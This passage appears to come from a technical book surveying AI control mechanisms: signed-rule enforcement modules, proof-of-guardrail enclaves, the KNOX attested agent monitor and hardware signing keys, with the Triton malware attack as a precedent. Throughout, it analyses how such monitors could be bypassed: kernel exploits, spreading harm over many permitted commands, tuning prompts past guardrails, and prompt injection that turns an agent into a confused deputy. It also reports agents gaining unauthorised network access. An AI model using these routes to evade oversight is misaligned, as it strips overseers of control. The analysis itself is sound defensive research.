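The flaw made the failure harder to undo. Wylie points out that the key modes work well against a first infection but do nothing once an attacker has compromised the controller. If an engineer had noticed the key at PROGRAM in July and turned it back, the controller would have looked locked without being locked. The change was also harder to find than an altered limit, which should show up when someone compares the safety program with the approved copy.

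Missing evidence is a third explanation, and it accounts for the two months between the shutdowns. In June the controller had stopped the plant, but the engineers had no sign that anyone had changed its software. If the early version of Triton also existed only in working memory, taking the controller out of service and sending it to a laboratory may have erased the proof. ICS-CERT's detection rule for the malware runs only on ordinary computers, not on controllers.

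Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a better chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that earlier attention to these signs could have cut the time it took to recognise the attack to less than ten days. That estimate is probably optimistic, because its analysts already knew what they were looking for. The key is a fairer example of a sign that staff could have noticed, since anyone who looked at the controller could see its position. Weingart's rule that tamper evidence is useless without regular checks applies here.

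Better evidence in June would probably have ended the campaign, but it would not have kept the intruders out in the first place.

### Why people leave the key at PROGRAM

Turning the key back is easy, but ICS-CERT's account makes the failure to do so look less careless. Safety programs have to change as plants change, so an operator can rarely leave the key at RUN permanently. Each change requires a visit to the cabinet before the work and another afterwards to turn the key back. An engineer who skips the second visit notices no difference, because the plant runs exactly as before.

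Many plants also put the safety controllers on the same network as the ordinary control system, because this saves wiring and lets operators see the safety readings on their usual screens. Dragos describes a safer arrangement in which a firewall lets readings out but blocks programming commands from outside. An engineer then has to walk to the safety workstation to change anything. Dragos considers this inconvenience acceptable because safety programs should change much less often than the rest of the plant's software.

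Some designers now propose using signed files for the rules of AI-controlled machines. This removes the risk that someone forgets to set a switch correctly, but access to the signing key must then be controlled.

### What changed afterwards

Schneider first responded mostly by advising owners to lock the controllers in cabinets, keep the safety network separate from every other network, and set operators' screens to show an alarm whenever the key is at PROGRAM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on the same advice, including the instruction to remove the key and store it securely. In 2022 the FBI added that operators should have a formal procedure for key positions and regularly audit the physical keys. The alarm is the best of these measures because it shows operators in their daily work when a controller is open to reprogramming, without making legitimate changes any harder.

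Schneider referred owners to IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial security, for guidance on network layout. The standard, the key switch and the recommendation to use the switch already existed. Dragos observed that even the older controller at the refinery would have resisted arbitrary program changes if its owner had followed the deployment instructions.

Schneider also offered to check customers' controllers for the malware. Customers supplied data from each controller, and Schneider reported whether Triton was present and how to remove it. From February 2019, only customers with a support contract could use the service.

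Schneider took longer to fix the flaw itself. It did so in version 11.3 of the Tricon controller, released in June 2018, and strengthened security again in the later Tricon CX. But industrial equipment stays in service for a long time, and in March 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still running older versions that were vulnerable to a similar attack. FireEye later found the attackers at a second facility, and the indictment alleges that in 2018 they tried to hack an American company that owned similar refineries.

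Newer Triconex controllers have protections beyond the physical key. Before the attack became public, Schneider had already removed two built-in backdoor accounts from them and added mutual authentication with X.509 certificates, the standard format for identifying a public key's owner. The workstation and the controller each prove that they hold the private key matching their certificate, so an unauthorized laptop on the safety network can no longer pose as the engineers' workstation.

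ICS-CERT called the certificates a stop-gap at best. They are stored on the programming workstation, so an intruder who controls the workstation can use them to approve a malicious program. This objection is hard to answer because the Petro Rabigh intruders were on that workstation. They would have needed to rewrite part of their malware, which ICS-CERT considered well within their ability.

An owner could keep the private key on a separate device that an engineer plugs in for each change, or require several people to approve each change, as some proposed enclosures for AI chips do. Even then, the engineers would be approving whatever the workstation showed them, and an intruder might show them one program and send another. The old key switch is therefore still useful. It can't check whether a program is good, but it requires a person to be standing at the controller.

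CISA advised relying less on protections on the controller and focusing on keeping attackers from reaching it. Petro Rabigh found that difficult too. After the August shutdown, its security team changed passwords and began requiring a login code sent by text message. The intruders, still in the office network, changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists and received the codes themselves.

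## Signed rules between a model and the machine it controls

At Petro Rabigh, anyone who controlled the engineers' workstation could reprogram a safety controller while its key was at PROGRAM. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with signed files and treats the AI system that operates the machine as the potential intruder. It puts a small computer between the AI and the motors, brakes or valves the AI controls. This computer checks every command against a set of signed rules and blocks or replaces any command that breaks one. The paper's main example is a self-driving car, so the design would need little change for the delivery vehicle with its limit of 30 km/h.

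Wang and colleagues want protection against an AI that makes a mistake, one that somebody has manipulated, and one that attacks the safety mechanism itself. For the last case, they imagine an AI that wants a catastrophe, knows the source code of every component and can work out the best possible attack. They call this "infinite intelligence".

### What the design assumes

One of the claim's three assumptions is that the AI and the machine run on physically separate devices, so the AI can reach the motor only through the enforcement computer. This separation is how the design tries to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

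Wang and colleagues assume that attacks come only through software and networks. The AI may use software to disturb hardware, but nobody physically opens the machine, and they explicitly exclude a robot that solders the AI's output to the control circuits. This assumption rules out the attacker IBM built the 4758 to resist, an owner with a drill and plenty of time. It also seems to rule out a mechanic whom the AI has persuaded to connect a cable.

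Finally, people can write reasonable rules for the foreseeable risks, and fully enforcing those rules is enough to keep the machine from threatening society. Wang and colleagues add that the rules only have to cover current and near-future dangers, because people can update them.

### The module and its rules

The enforcement module has an interpreter, a rule engine and the rules, which it stores as data. The interpreter translates rules from near-ordinary language into a formal version, and the engine applies them. Transport specialists could therefore change a rule without asking a programmer.

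One example in the paper limits steering. If the AI asks for a steering angle above the maximum, the module sets the angle to the maximum, which depends on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues don't give the formula, but a simple one follows from the geometry of a turning car. To keep sideways acceleration below a limit a, a car with wheelbase L and speed v needs

maximum angle = arctan(a × L / v²)

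With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s², the wheels may turn about 7 degrees at 30 km/h and about 1 degree at 80 km/h. This kind of rule suits the module because it needs only two numbers and no judgement, but it would also block a sharp swerve to avoid a child.

The rule language is deliberately weak. It allows no recursion (a rule can't call itself) and no probabilities, and every rule must be equivalent to a Boolean expression, a decision tree or a finite state machine. The decision logic may only compute an answer from its inputs, without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues want the module to be simple enough to test in every case or prove correct, which is Anderson's third requirement.

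Some of their suggestions work against this. They propose building on existing rule engines such as NASA's CLIPS, the business-rules system Drools, or Prolog. These general-purpose systems have been used for many years, but long use doesn't amount to an exhaustive check, and recursion is central to Prolog. The interpreter also needs checking, because if it mistranslates a rule, the module will enforce something else even though the signed text is intact. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) outlines a way to keep the checker small, in which the AI or a helper program attaches to each action a short cryptographic proof that the action meets a formal specification.

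Perception is harder to include. Wang and colleagues count "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles" among the rules clear enough to formalise. Their language can handle a distance reading from a radar but not a camera image, since a greyscale picture of one million pixels can take 256^1,000,000 different values, and the programs that recognise children in pictures are neural networks. The module must either trust such a network or rely on cruder sensors.

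Other designs get the facts from outside sources. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent can't carry out certain actions itself. It has to collect a signed statement from an independent service for each precondition and send them all to a central hub, which decides whether to allow the action. The agent can't forge the statements because it lacks the services' keys. This could work for a refund or a delivery order, but collecting signatures would take too long when a car is about to hit something.

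Designers also have to choose what happens after a refusal. Wang and colleagues' module can replace the refused command with a safe one defined by the rules, drop it, or send back an error so that the AI tries again. Dropping a command is not always safe. If a vehicle is heading for a wall and the module drops a bad steering command, the vehicle still hits the wall unless a rule makes the module brake. Their formal model treats silence from the AI as a "no operation" command, so a rule could turn silence into braking as well. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes similar checks on the tool calls of office agents. These are designed to let the original action go ahead if a check crashes, which would be alarming in a vehicle.

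### Changing a rule

The enforcement computer contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements of the start-up software. A secure boot chain checks the operating system and the enforcement module, and the module checks the rules. Two signing terminals are kept outside the vehicle, one for the rules and one for the module's code. Both stay offline and are switched on only for signing. Each signer carries a USB device whose chip generates the private key and never releases it.

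A rule change takes ten steps:

1. The signer plugs the USB device into the rule-signing terminal.
2. The signer starts the signing program and asks it to sign the new rules.
3. The program computes the hash of the rules.
4. It sends the hash to the chip in the USB device.
5. The chip signs the hash with its private key.
6. The program collects the signature.
7. Somebody copies the rules and the signature to the enforcement module.
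8. The module computes the hash of the rules it has received.
9. It applies its built-in public key to the signature.
10. If the result matches the hash, it loads the rules.

The copying in step 7 needs no protection because any change made during copying causes step 10 to fail. The prototype's module also checks a version number before it accepts an update, which is a form of rollback protection if the old number is stored safely. *Mandato* (2026), a similar design for office agents that is still being built, adds expiry dates and a way to revoke a signed permission early.

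Wang and colleagues suggest that important changes could need signatures from any M of N authorised people, as with a parliamentary majority. Suppose three of five officials must sign, and each has an independent 5% chance of taking a bribe. The chance that at least three take one is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer. However, three officials who lose their keys or refuse to sign can block every update, including an urgent correction. In general, N − M + 1 people can block an update, so raising M to prevent bad changes also reduces the number of people needed to block good ones.

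The calculation assumes that the officials fail independently, but one deception can mislead all of them. The chip in the USB device receives only a hash, so it signs whatever the terminal sends. The terminal is well protected, but somebody has to bring the rules to it. If an intruder has changed 30 to 80 on the computer where the experts wrote the draft, and nobody rereads the text, every official signs the altered file and the module accepts it. Wang and colleagues address the risk of a leaked private key by noting that the chip can't export one, but that doesn't stop a deceived official from signing the wrong rules.

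*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Before an AI agent starts work or reads any outside material, its operator registers the hash of the document to be signed through a channel the agent can't use. The system then refuses to sign any other file. This works only if the document is finished beforehand, which should usually be true of safety rules. A committee could announce the hash of the text it approved, and each signer could compare it with the hash on the terminal.

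Comparing hashes would not stop officials if the AI had persuaded them that 80 was a safe limit. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for signed licences that give an AI agent a fixed computing budget, makes it a basic assumption that the holder of the signing key can be trusted, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives. It also leaves people to judge whether an agent caused harm, because the hardware can't.

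### What the proof proves

Wang and colleagues give a formal proof that every command leaving the module is acceptable, whatever the AI sends. Write c for the AI's command, s for the state of the vehicle, and qr for the approved rules. The function rectify(c, qr, s) gives the command that results from applying those rules correctly. In plain terms, the proof goes like this:

1. The platform loads a module only if its hash matches the one its developer signed. Equal hashes mean equal files, so the loaded module is the approved one.
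2. The module loads rules only if their hash matches the one the rule-maker signed. By the same reasoning, the loaded rules are qr.
3. The approved module applies rules correctly, so its output is rectify(c, qr, s).
4. People have written adequate rules, so rectify(c, qr, s) is acceptable in every state, whatever c is.

Only step 4 concerns safety, and it restates the third assumption in symbols. If the value in the approved file is 80, the first three steps still hold and show that the vehicle will enforce 80, whether or not 80 is safe. The argument can establish that the rules in force are the ones somebody signed, which is useful, but it doesn't prove that those rules are adequate.

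Wang and colleagues concede that the completeness of the rules is outside their scope, and they say it is not a technical issue. That concession is hard to reconcile with the phrase "provable safety" in their subtitle.

The proof has a further gap between steps 2 and 4. The third assumption, as formalised, is only that an adequate set of rules *exists*, but the proof then treats that set as the one the officials signed. If the officials signed the wrong draft while an adequate one exists, the assumption holds but the vehicle is still unsafe.

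The proof contains no attack either. The AI appears in it only as the source of c, and step 3 assumes the module is correct. The paper seems to have received no published reply, and some of its errors suggest that the text needed a closer check, though they don't weaken the design. The printed formula for step 2 compares the approved file's hash with itself instead of with the loaded file's hash. The literature review credits three works to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Amodei, but the reference list credits them to Yampolskiy, Barbosa and Barbosa, and Kieseberg and colleagues.

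### Equal hashes, different files

Steps 1 and 2 rely on an axiom that two files have the same hash only if they are identical. This is false for any hash of fixed length. SHA-256, which the prototype uses, has 2^256 possible outputs, and there are 2^8000 different files of 1,000 bytes, so on average 2^7744 of those files share each hash. Some of them are almost certainly valid rule files with a limit of 80 and the same hash as the approved one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a file, but that is a weaker claim than the axiom.

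Wang and colleagues allow for an "astronomically small" chance of a collision, but that is the chance of one happening by accident, and an attacker would search for one deliberately. How much this matters depends on what "infinite intelligence" means. An AI with unlimited computing power could defeat the design by trying files until one matched the signed hash, or by working out the private key from the public key. Signatures could hold against an AI with perfect knowledge but an ordinary amount of computing power if the mathematical problems behind them are hard, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. The abstract's claim is roughly this narrower one, since it refers to "well-established cryptographic assumptions".

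Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues go further, stating that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They calculate that if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years. But faster attacks are known against the signature methods they list. For 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, the best known attack on ordinary computers needs around 2^128 steps, which would still take the same processors about 3.5 billion years at one step per clock cycle. A sufficiently large quantum computer, though, could break all three methods on their list (Ed25519, RSA-3072 and ECDSA).

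### The program while it runs

An AI with this much knowledge would probably try to bypass the cryptography rather than break it. The design checks signatures when software loads, so it could miss a change like the one Triton made, which affected only the working copy in memory.

Wang and colleagues list nine attack paths, and many of their answers depend on one another. The AI can't bypass the module, because the operating system lets only the module reach the motor. It can't alter either one, because the trusted platform checks both. It can't alter the trusted platform, because the platform protects itself against software attacks. They give little argument for this last point, although the platform is the design's root of trust and they assume the opponent knows every flaw in it.

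The prototype runs Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large to check. The AI is connected to this computer so that it can send commands. If the software that receives them has an exploitable fault, a malformed message could give the AI control of the running kernel. The AI could then drive the motor directly, even though every file on the disk would still have a valid signature.

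*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 forum post, recommends starting with a verified microkernel, a very small operating system core that has been proved free of certain common faults, such as buffer overflows. This would suit the design much better than Linux, although the module and its interpreter would also need to be verified.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the module on a path-planning puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, had to find a way across a grid with some blocked squares. They generated ten random maps for each grid size and measured how often the model succeeded.

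| Grid | Model alone | Model with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

The module checked each step and, when the model tried to enter an impassable square, returned an error message explaining the problem. The model then tried again until it proposed a legal step. Wang and colleagues mention no limit on the number of attempts. With enough attempts, a program that chose its steps at random would also cross any map that has a route, so we can learn little about the model from the 100% result. There were no illegal steps because the module allowed only legal ones.

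Ten maps is also a small sample. Even with no failures, the true failure rate for maps of that size could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the test is almost no evidence of how the module would perform against a highly intelligent AI with bad intentions. GPT-4o-mini was a weak model even in 2025, and its task was to cross a grid, not to defeat the module. Wang and colleagues say the experiment also covered malicious commands, but they report no separate result for them.

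They conclude that the module prevents the worst behaviour without limiting the best. On this grid that is true almost by definition, because no good route crosses an impassable square. Results elsewhere are mixed. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, added fixed checks to AI agents on three standard benchmarks. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a refusal told them what to correct. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested robots with a safety envelope that limited their movements. Under deliberate provocation, the envelope removed at least 98.2% of violations on five single-arm tasks, but the robots completed no task while it was on. Without the envelope, they had succeeded at only one of the six tasks in the test, so it is unclear how much the envelope reduces task completion.

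Wang and colleagues ran two further tests on the seal. In the first, Linux would not run the module's program file after they altered it, and would not open the rules file after they altered that. In the second, a program called "malicious_ai" on the enforcement computer tried to open the device file that represents the actuators. A small check inside the kernel, which lets only the module's process open that file, blocked the attempt.

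Wang and colleagues say this check works even against root, the administrator account. That is doubtful, because their printed code identifies the device by its file name. An attacker with root privileges could probably create a second entry for the same device under another name, which the check would miss. *ClawLess* (2026), a system that polices AI agents with the same kernel mechanism, illustrates the general difficulty of turning a high-level policy into checks on individual requests to the operating system, when the permission a request needs can depend on its details.

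### Harm that builds up over many commands

The proof covers one command at a time. Suppose the rules allow the delivery vehicle to carry one can of petrol per trip. An AI that wants forty cans in one basement can order forty trips, and the vehicle's speed, position and load will follow the rules on each one.

A module can forbid this in principle. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied monitors that observe only the steps a program takes and stop it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs at a definite point and can be detected from the steps taken so far. "No more than two cans per address per month" meets this condition because the monitor can count the cans. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves a similar result for gates that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A gate can enforce such a policy if it can determine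 from the history whether the policy still holds.

The module therefore needs a memory, and it is not clear that Wang and colleagues give it one. They forbid the decision logic to change any stored state, yet they allow rules written as finite state machines, which must store their current state. In the proof, s includes values that the controller calculates from its sensors, and a count of earlier deliveries could perhaps be one of them. The program that kept this count would need the same protection as the module. Memory also makes exhaustive testing harder. A counter with 1,000 possible values multiplies the number of cases by 1,000, and ten such counters multiply it by 10^30.

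A list of permitted actions can fail badly if it is applied without memory of earlier actions. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), such a list let an agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of 48 cases where the agent had drifted from its task. The cases were designed to expose this weakness, so the figure doesn't show how often it occurs in practice. But the need for memory seems common. *ActPlane* (2026) found that many policies for AI agents concern the order of events or the flow of data, which can't be checked by looking at a single action.

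One module's memory may not be enough. If forty vehicles deliver one can each, each vehicle's module counts only one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes a system called FORGE that is closer to what this case needs, because its rules can depend on earlier events and apply across several agents. Some patterns may also be too vague to detect by counting. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) warns that recognising harmful behaviour in a long history may require probabilistic methods, which Wang and colleagues' rule language excludes.

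People who approve commands one by one have the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends out a file derived from raw invoice data. An approver who sees only the file and its destination can't recognise the violation, because they don't know what the agent made the file from.

Memory does not help with rules about everything a program might ever do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who must approve or reject an AI's program before it runs. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle shows that no finite set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without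 also approving an unsafe one, although watching a program run will catch any violation when it happens.

Wang and colleagues' module mostly avoids this limit because it checks commands as they arrive. The limit would apply again if the AI could submit whole programs for approval. It also applies to open-ended duties, such as a rule that every customer must eventually receive their parcel. No finite record can show that the AI has broken this rule, because the parcel could still arrive later. A deadline of two days would make the rule checkable.

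### Whether people can write adequate rules

Hong and colleagues provide some evidence on the third assumption. They examined 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents and found that 61% stated no rules. Another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing unsafe requests, without defining "unsafe".

They then took 126 requirements from three sets of checkable rules, one of which language models had written for the study. Fixed program checks could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The checks could enforce 17 out of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, but only 34 out of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. They could not enforce a rule against offering customers compensation unless they "explicitly" ask for it, because somebody has to judge what counts as explicit. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that a program could enforce, in which the customer has to reply with the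 exact word "compensation", but many customers with a fair claim would never do that.

These figures count only rules that somebody had already written down, so they don't measure whether the rules were sufficient. But all five benchmarks with checkable rules for an agent's general conduct involved agents with a narrow job and a few tools. That is mildly encouraging for a valve or a delivery vehicle, but less so for finance, healthcare and defence, where Wang and colleagues hope to extend the design.

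Driving may be too broad a task for signed rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is a well-known attempt to express safe driving in formulas. One commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* objected that it is nowhere near a full formal account. The software may misread the layout of the road even when the sensors are accurate, or an obstruction may force the car off the road for a few metres. The commenter also quotes a passage from the rules about a crowded school drop-off zone, where people instinctively drive with extra caution. A signed file could set a limit of 15 km/h near schools at certain hours, but whoever writes it would have to foresee events outside those hours, such as a school fair on a Saturday.

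## Guardrails that prove they ran

The owner of a vehicle with signed rules can at least inspect the computer that enforces them, but someone who uses an AI agent over the internet sees only its replies. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers, using either fixed rules or a model trained to recognise unsafe text. Suppose a Telegram bot gives financial advice, and its developer says a guardrail checks every answer. If the guardrail finds nothing wrong, it usually passes the answer on unchanged, so the user sees the same text whether or not the guardrail ran.

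The developer has some reason to leave the guardrail out, since it slows the bot down and blocks some harmless answers. Publishing the guardrail's code doesn't prove that it ran, because the developer could publish one program and run another. An auditor could inspect the server, but the developer may not want to reveal the bot's prompts, and bots that work across several platforms have no auditor that everyone trusts.

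Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use an enclave instead in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their system attaches a signed document to an answer, and anyone can check the document without seeing the developer's private work.

### How the proof works

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program and publishes the code.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper and measures it, which gives a hash m.
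3. The developer loads the private agent, including its prompts, into the running wrapper. The enclave does not measure the agent, so it stays secret.
4. A user sends a question x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response r.
5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the enclave signs a document containing m and d.
6. The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published code, and compares d with the hash of the question they asked and the answer they received.

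Step 5 links the program to one particular answer, which an ordinary attestation doesn't do. If the developer edits the guardrail, m changes, and if he edits the answer afterwards, it no longer matches d. He also can't put a false d in the document, because the wrapper computes d and m covers the wrapper's code.

The developer can still change the guardrail at any time, but each change produces a new measurement. This makes the protection tamper-evident, but it depends on users checking. In the Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The bot advises against it and adds a summary with the line "tee_verified: true". Any bot can write that line, so a user who doesn't run the check learns nothing from it. A dishonest developer could also run a second copy of the bot without a guardrail for users who don't ask for a proof.

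The demonstration also leaves the user's question out of the hash. This is a weakness because the developer relays the messages and could give the agent a different question. For example, a user who asked about investing $20,000 could receive the answer "Yes, that is a sensible amount to invest", with a valid proof, when the agent had been asked about $20. The full design prevents this by including the question, x, in the hash.

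### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, and ran it in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of the technology. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. The user's check caught every change. This suggests that they implemented the checks correctly, but any sound hash and signature would give the same result. In these tests, they did not attack the enclave or try to bypass the guardrail from inside it.

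They also ran two guardrails both in the enclave and on an ordinary server to compare the speeds. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response to the same questions | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
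| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the response to the same questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. Response times varied a lot between questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but delays of this size are tolerable in a chat.

The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the guardrail and everything it depends on, including a Linux kernel, must fit in memory. Running one bot all month would cost about $140 instead of $8, which a business can afford but is a lot for a hobbyist. These figures don't include the language models, which ran elsewhere.

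### What gets through with a valid proof

In these tests, Llama Guard 3 recognised 54 of every 100 unsafe texts (a recall of 0.54), so the other 46 would pass with a valid proof.

The guardrail still reduces risk. It correctly passed 89% of the safe texts. Suppose that 50 of a bot's 1,000 answers are unsafe. At these rates, the guardrail stops 27 of them and lets 23 through. It also passes about 845 of the 950 safe answers and withholds the other 105 or so. Unsafe answers fall from 5% to about 2.6% of the answers users see. A user with proof that the guardrail ran therefore knows that the risk is roughly half what it would have been without it.

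That calculation assumes that unsafe answers are accidents. A malicious developer can do much worse, because he has the guardrail's code and can test prompts on his own copy until bad advice gets through. SaharaLabsAI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents*, the project's web page, warns that such a developer would still produce valid proofs. Keeping the guardrail secret would make this attack harder, but users would then not know which program the measurement represented. Jin and colleagues write that the system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers regard as best practice, and expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement.

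The private agent is another way to bypass the guardrail. It runs inside the enclave but isn't part of the measurement, so if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run its own commands, it can skip the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts into the wrapper, not programs. This would make it easier to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, though the wrapper would still have to be free of such flaws.

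Llama Guard, part of the guardrail, ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, and acted on the verdict it got back. The proof shows that the wrapper asked OpenRouter for a verdict, but not that Llama Guard produced it. GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, also ran outside the enclave. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to decide whether to trust that service. Forough and colleagues note more generally that protecting one component of an agent's pipeline doesn't automatically protect the rest.

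A measurement can also miss settings that matter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the security company Trail of Bits stressed this problem as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. If a guardrail took its threshold for "unsafe" from an unmeasured setting, the developer could raise the threshold until nothing counted as unsafe, without changing m. Users also need to be able to build the wrapper from the published code and get exactly the same file, which Gloria Z notes is not yet normal practice.

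If a guardrail checks only the final answer, users can simply run its public code on that answer themselves. A proof is more useful for people who lack the hardware or patience to do that, and for guardrails that check tool calls the user never sees.

### KNOX and the record of a whole task

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to everything an agent does during a task, and is designed for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies test AI systems before selling them. The regulator needs a record the company can't have altered, and the company wants to keep its model's weights private. KNOX runs the agent inside an Intel TDX enclave and the models on an Nvidia H100 with its own memory protection.

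Two models split the work. A *planner* reads the user's request and lists the tool calls to make. An *executor* makes the calls and reads the results, including web pages and emails that may contain an attacker's instructions. The planner never sees these results.

The planner's list goes into an *attested policy manifest*. For a request to summarise a report and email the result to an auditor, a simplified manifest might be:

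```
1. Terminal: summarize report.csv
2. Gmail: send email to auditor@acme.com
limits: 8 turns, 1 process, files up to 64 MB
```

The enclave signs the manifest together with the request, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive one. A reference monitor, in Anderson's sense, then checks each action before it happens:

- The tool call must match the next entry on the list exactly. If a web page tells the executor to email somebody else, the hash of the call differs from the expected one and the monitor blocks it.
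- The tool may make only certain system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start a program. The monitor can't see what happens inside a tool, so the Linux kernel enforces these limits.
- The task must stop when it reaches a time or resource limit, or when somebody sends a stop signal.
- Disclosures of personal data must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US law on health records.

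A language model checks whether a disclosure is legal using five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is sent. For example, the law may allow a hospital's agent to send lab results to an insurer for payment but forbid sending the same results to a marketing company.

The monitor records every action and verdict in an *attested execution graph*. Each entry includes a value that depends on the one before it:

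c_i = Hash(c_{i−1}, i, m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of the contents of entry i. Anyone who deletes, alters or reorders an entry changes the final value, so a single hardware signature on that value can protect the whole log. When several agents work in parallel, the signature also covers a hash of the graph's shape. The chain would be worthless without the signature, because anyone can compute a consistent chain for an invented log. This is a clear improvement on the logging Li and colleagues examined, in which coding agents wrote their own audit logs.

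### How well KNOX worked

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on simulated versions of 40 services, including Gmail and Slack, with three small open-weight models as executors. The checks on tool calls, system calls and stopping made no mistakes, but the legal check was less reliable. The error-free results were expected because those checks are exact comparisons with a list, and the simulated tools returned only placeholder responses.

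| Executor | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma as the executor, about 18% of unlawful disclosures went ahead, and the signed log would record that the judge had not objected. Duddu and colleagues write that the monitor "prevents any deviation", which doesn't fit this result. They counted only cases in which the executor disclosed protected data, so the percentages may be based on far fewer than the 75 non-compliant cases in the test set. For example, blocking 9 out of 11 disclosures gives 81.8%.

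The judge can also answer that a law does not apply. The monitor then lets the action go ahead and leaves it for a person to review, which may be too late for a patient whose records have already gone out. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the judge's accuracy but did not prove it, and they suggest replacing the judge with formally verified checks or adding more judges. A regulator can confirm from the log which judge was used, test that judge on other cases and decide whether to rely on it.

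The hardware signature doesn't prove that the kernel applied the system-call limits. It covers the state of the enclave at launch, whereas KNOX sets new kernel limits for each request. A regulator can see which calls the manifest allowed but can't tell from the signature whether the kernel enforced those limits. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden calls, and the kernel's limits stopped the rest. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave the fix for future work. Later in the paper, they claim that regulators could confirm that the kernel had enforced a ban on network access, but with KNOX as it stands, that would require more evidence than the signature. They have in mind cases such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents gained unauthorised access to the network.

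The bigger weakness is that the planner writes most of the rules. If it puts an email to a competitor on the list, the monitor will allow the email unless the judge objects. Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and the executor are standard open-weight models from trusted sources, and that an attacker can tamper only with the outside material the executor reads. A company's own unreleased model, an obvious candidate for a regulatory sandbox, doesn't meet the first assumption. They also exclude physical attacks on the machine, although the company under test may own it.

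A fixed list makes some ordinary tasks impossible. An agent that has to email the cheapest of ten suppliers can't know which address to use until it has compared their prices, so the monitor would block a legitimate email. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where the share of blocked actions is useful to a regulator, but it would be harder to accept in a product.

All four checks together added at most 0.42% to the running time, and the hardware signature took about 4 ms. These figures cover the checking and record-keeping, but not the judge model's time to reach a verdict or the slowdown from running models in an enclave, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

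### Signing keys that an agent can use

Some agents need to sign things, such as program changes or finished documents. If the private key is in an ordinary file, an attacker who can give the agent instructions may get it to reveal the key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, two researchers at Huawei studied keeping the key in a security chip that the agent calls as a tool.

The chip prevents theft, because there is no key file for the agent to read, but it doesn't prevent misuse. It signs any request that arrives through a valid session, and nothing in the request shows whether it came from the operator or from an instruction hidden in an email. Security specialists call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, because it has real authority and can be led to use it for someone else. The attack on IBM's CCA software worked in a similar way, through commands that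 the card was supposed to accept.

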